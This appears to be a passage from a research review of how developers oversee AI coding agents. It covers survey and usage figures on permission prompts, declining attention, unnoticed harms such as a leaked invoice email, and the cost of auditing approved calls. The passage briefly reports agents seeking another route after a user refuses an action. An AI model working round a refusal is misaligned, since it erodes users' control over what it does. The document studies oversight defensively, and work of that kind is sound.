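| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
| Look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
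| Look more carefully at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Sometimes reduce or skip reading the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

People mostly decide how closely to check an action by its type and whether it surprises them. Both cues work reasonably well for local violations. A request to delete a folder or gain administrator rights stands out in the prompt, and 56.1% of respondents said they would never grant administrator rights. The email to the auditor has neither cue, because it deletes nothing and doesn't surprise the user, who asked for it.

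A developer also needs to have followed the run to be surprised by a request. One who has watched the agent edit three files notices when it asks to change a fourth in another project, but one who has just come back can compare the request only with the original task.

Respondents worried least about agents reading files. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and only about a quarter watched which files the agent read. That is reasonable given that an agent can do less damage with read-only access, but it means people pay the least attention to the step where attacks usually begin.

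Interviewees described several ways of falling behind. Some got too many prompts. One said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests", and another complained about having to click something every ten seconds. One with three hours left to deliver said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another couldn't tell what an agent's subagents were doing or what instructions they had. Subagents are helpers that an agent gives parts of a job to, and they often work in parallel.

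Interviewees often gave up reading the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it. One felt that following it closely turned him from someone who benefits from AI into someone who maintains it. Another once found that the reasoning had vanished when the final answer appeared. That interviewee had a worse record to work from than the participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, who complained that a full trace was hard to go back through but still had it.

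Refusing a request can also leave the user less sure of what the agent is doing. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. He couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way round his refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that agents often look for another route after a refusal, which is frequently what the user wants. They suggest letting users say whether they are refusing one action or every way of achieving the same end. They also recommend that prompts state whether an action can be undone, and that designers not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since people may click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry.

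Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports. Volunteers with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to respond. The survey also can't show whether habits differed between tools or between junior and senior staff.

### Where stated habits match the records

The interviews and the records agree well on planning. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues put a great deal of effort into revising plans, and Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. Users who habitually ask for a better version would reject plans at a rate like that even if none of the plans were dangerous.

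The survey and the usage records both point to fading attention too. A third of survey respondents said they had become less careful, and the records show users adding standing rules and turning to automatic approval as they gain experience. Neither finding shows why. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues stopped caring because the requests were all alike, while another came to trust the tools more as they matured. A company's records would show both as people who approve nearly everything.

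Evidence from outside the companies suggests that developers do pay attention to results. *SWE-chat* (2026) classified real coding sessions by how users behaved, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who meticulously corrects the agent's output. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.9% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand. A user can check finished code closely and still be careless about approval prompts. Reviewing results afterwards lets her repair the code, but not recall an email the agent has already sent.

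The accounts of monitoring are harder to reconcile. Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants rarely watched agents work, while 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and Anthropic treats interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. Part of the disagreement comes from what people were counting. Someone who stops one run a week can truthfully report stopping agents, and 40.2% of the same respondents also said they let the agent run with little monitoring. Agents also changed a good deal between the summers of 2025 and 2026, which may explain some of the difference. The indirect signs that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe, such as a run taking too long, match one of the main reasons for interruption in Anthropic's data, so people may be interrupting runs they haven't followed.

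Some survey answers seem to conflict. While 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Similarly, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Respondents may have understood their agents in general but not what they did in a particular run. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain their answers instead of choosing from a list, described their understanding as partial or absent.

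An approval rate of 97% can't show whether the 47.7% were exaggerating. Comparing how long each prompt stayed open with the length of its command would be better evidence, because it would show which approvals came too fast for anyone to have read the command. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such figures in the accounts discussed here.

### Harm that nobody noticed

If the invoice leak had happened in real use, the company's records would show only another approved prompt. The user would remember a routine email or nothing at all if a researcher interviewed her a month later. People can describe the mistakes they caught or later learned about, but not the ones they never noticed, so their accounts make their supervision of agents seem better than it was.

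Records could in principle do better, because the log of the run still contains the evidence of the copied rows. An auditor could take a random sample of approved calls, reconstruct what each one did and check whether the user had allowed it. But harmful calls are rare. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an auditor would need to check 100,000 approved calls to find about 100 harmful ones, which would mean using a model as the grader. If the model wrongly marked 1% of the harmless calls, it would raise 999 false alarms, and only about 1 in 11 marked calls would be harmful even if it missed none.

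This is probably a good reason for Anthropic to have started from flagged sessions, where harm is more concentrated. But a pipeline flags only what it can detect, so the sample would not include any leak it missed. People would have to read the calls that the model marked and some of those it passed, alongside the user's restrictions and the whole run. Trained reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* needed 8 to 12 minutes per run. At that rate, checking 1,100 marked calls from different runs would take roughly 150 to 220 hours.
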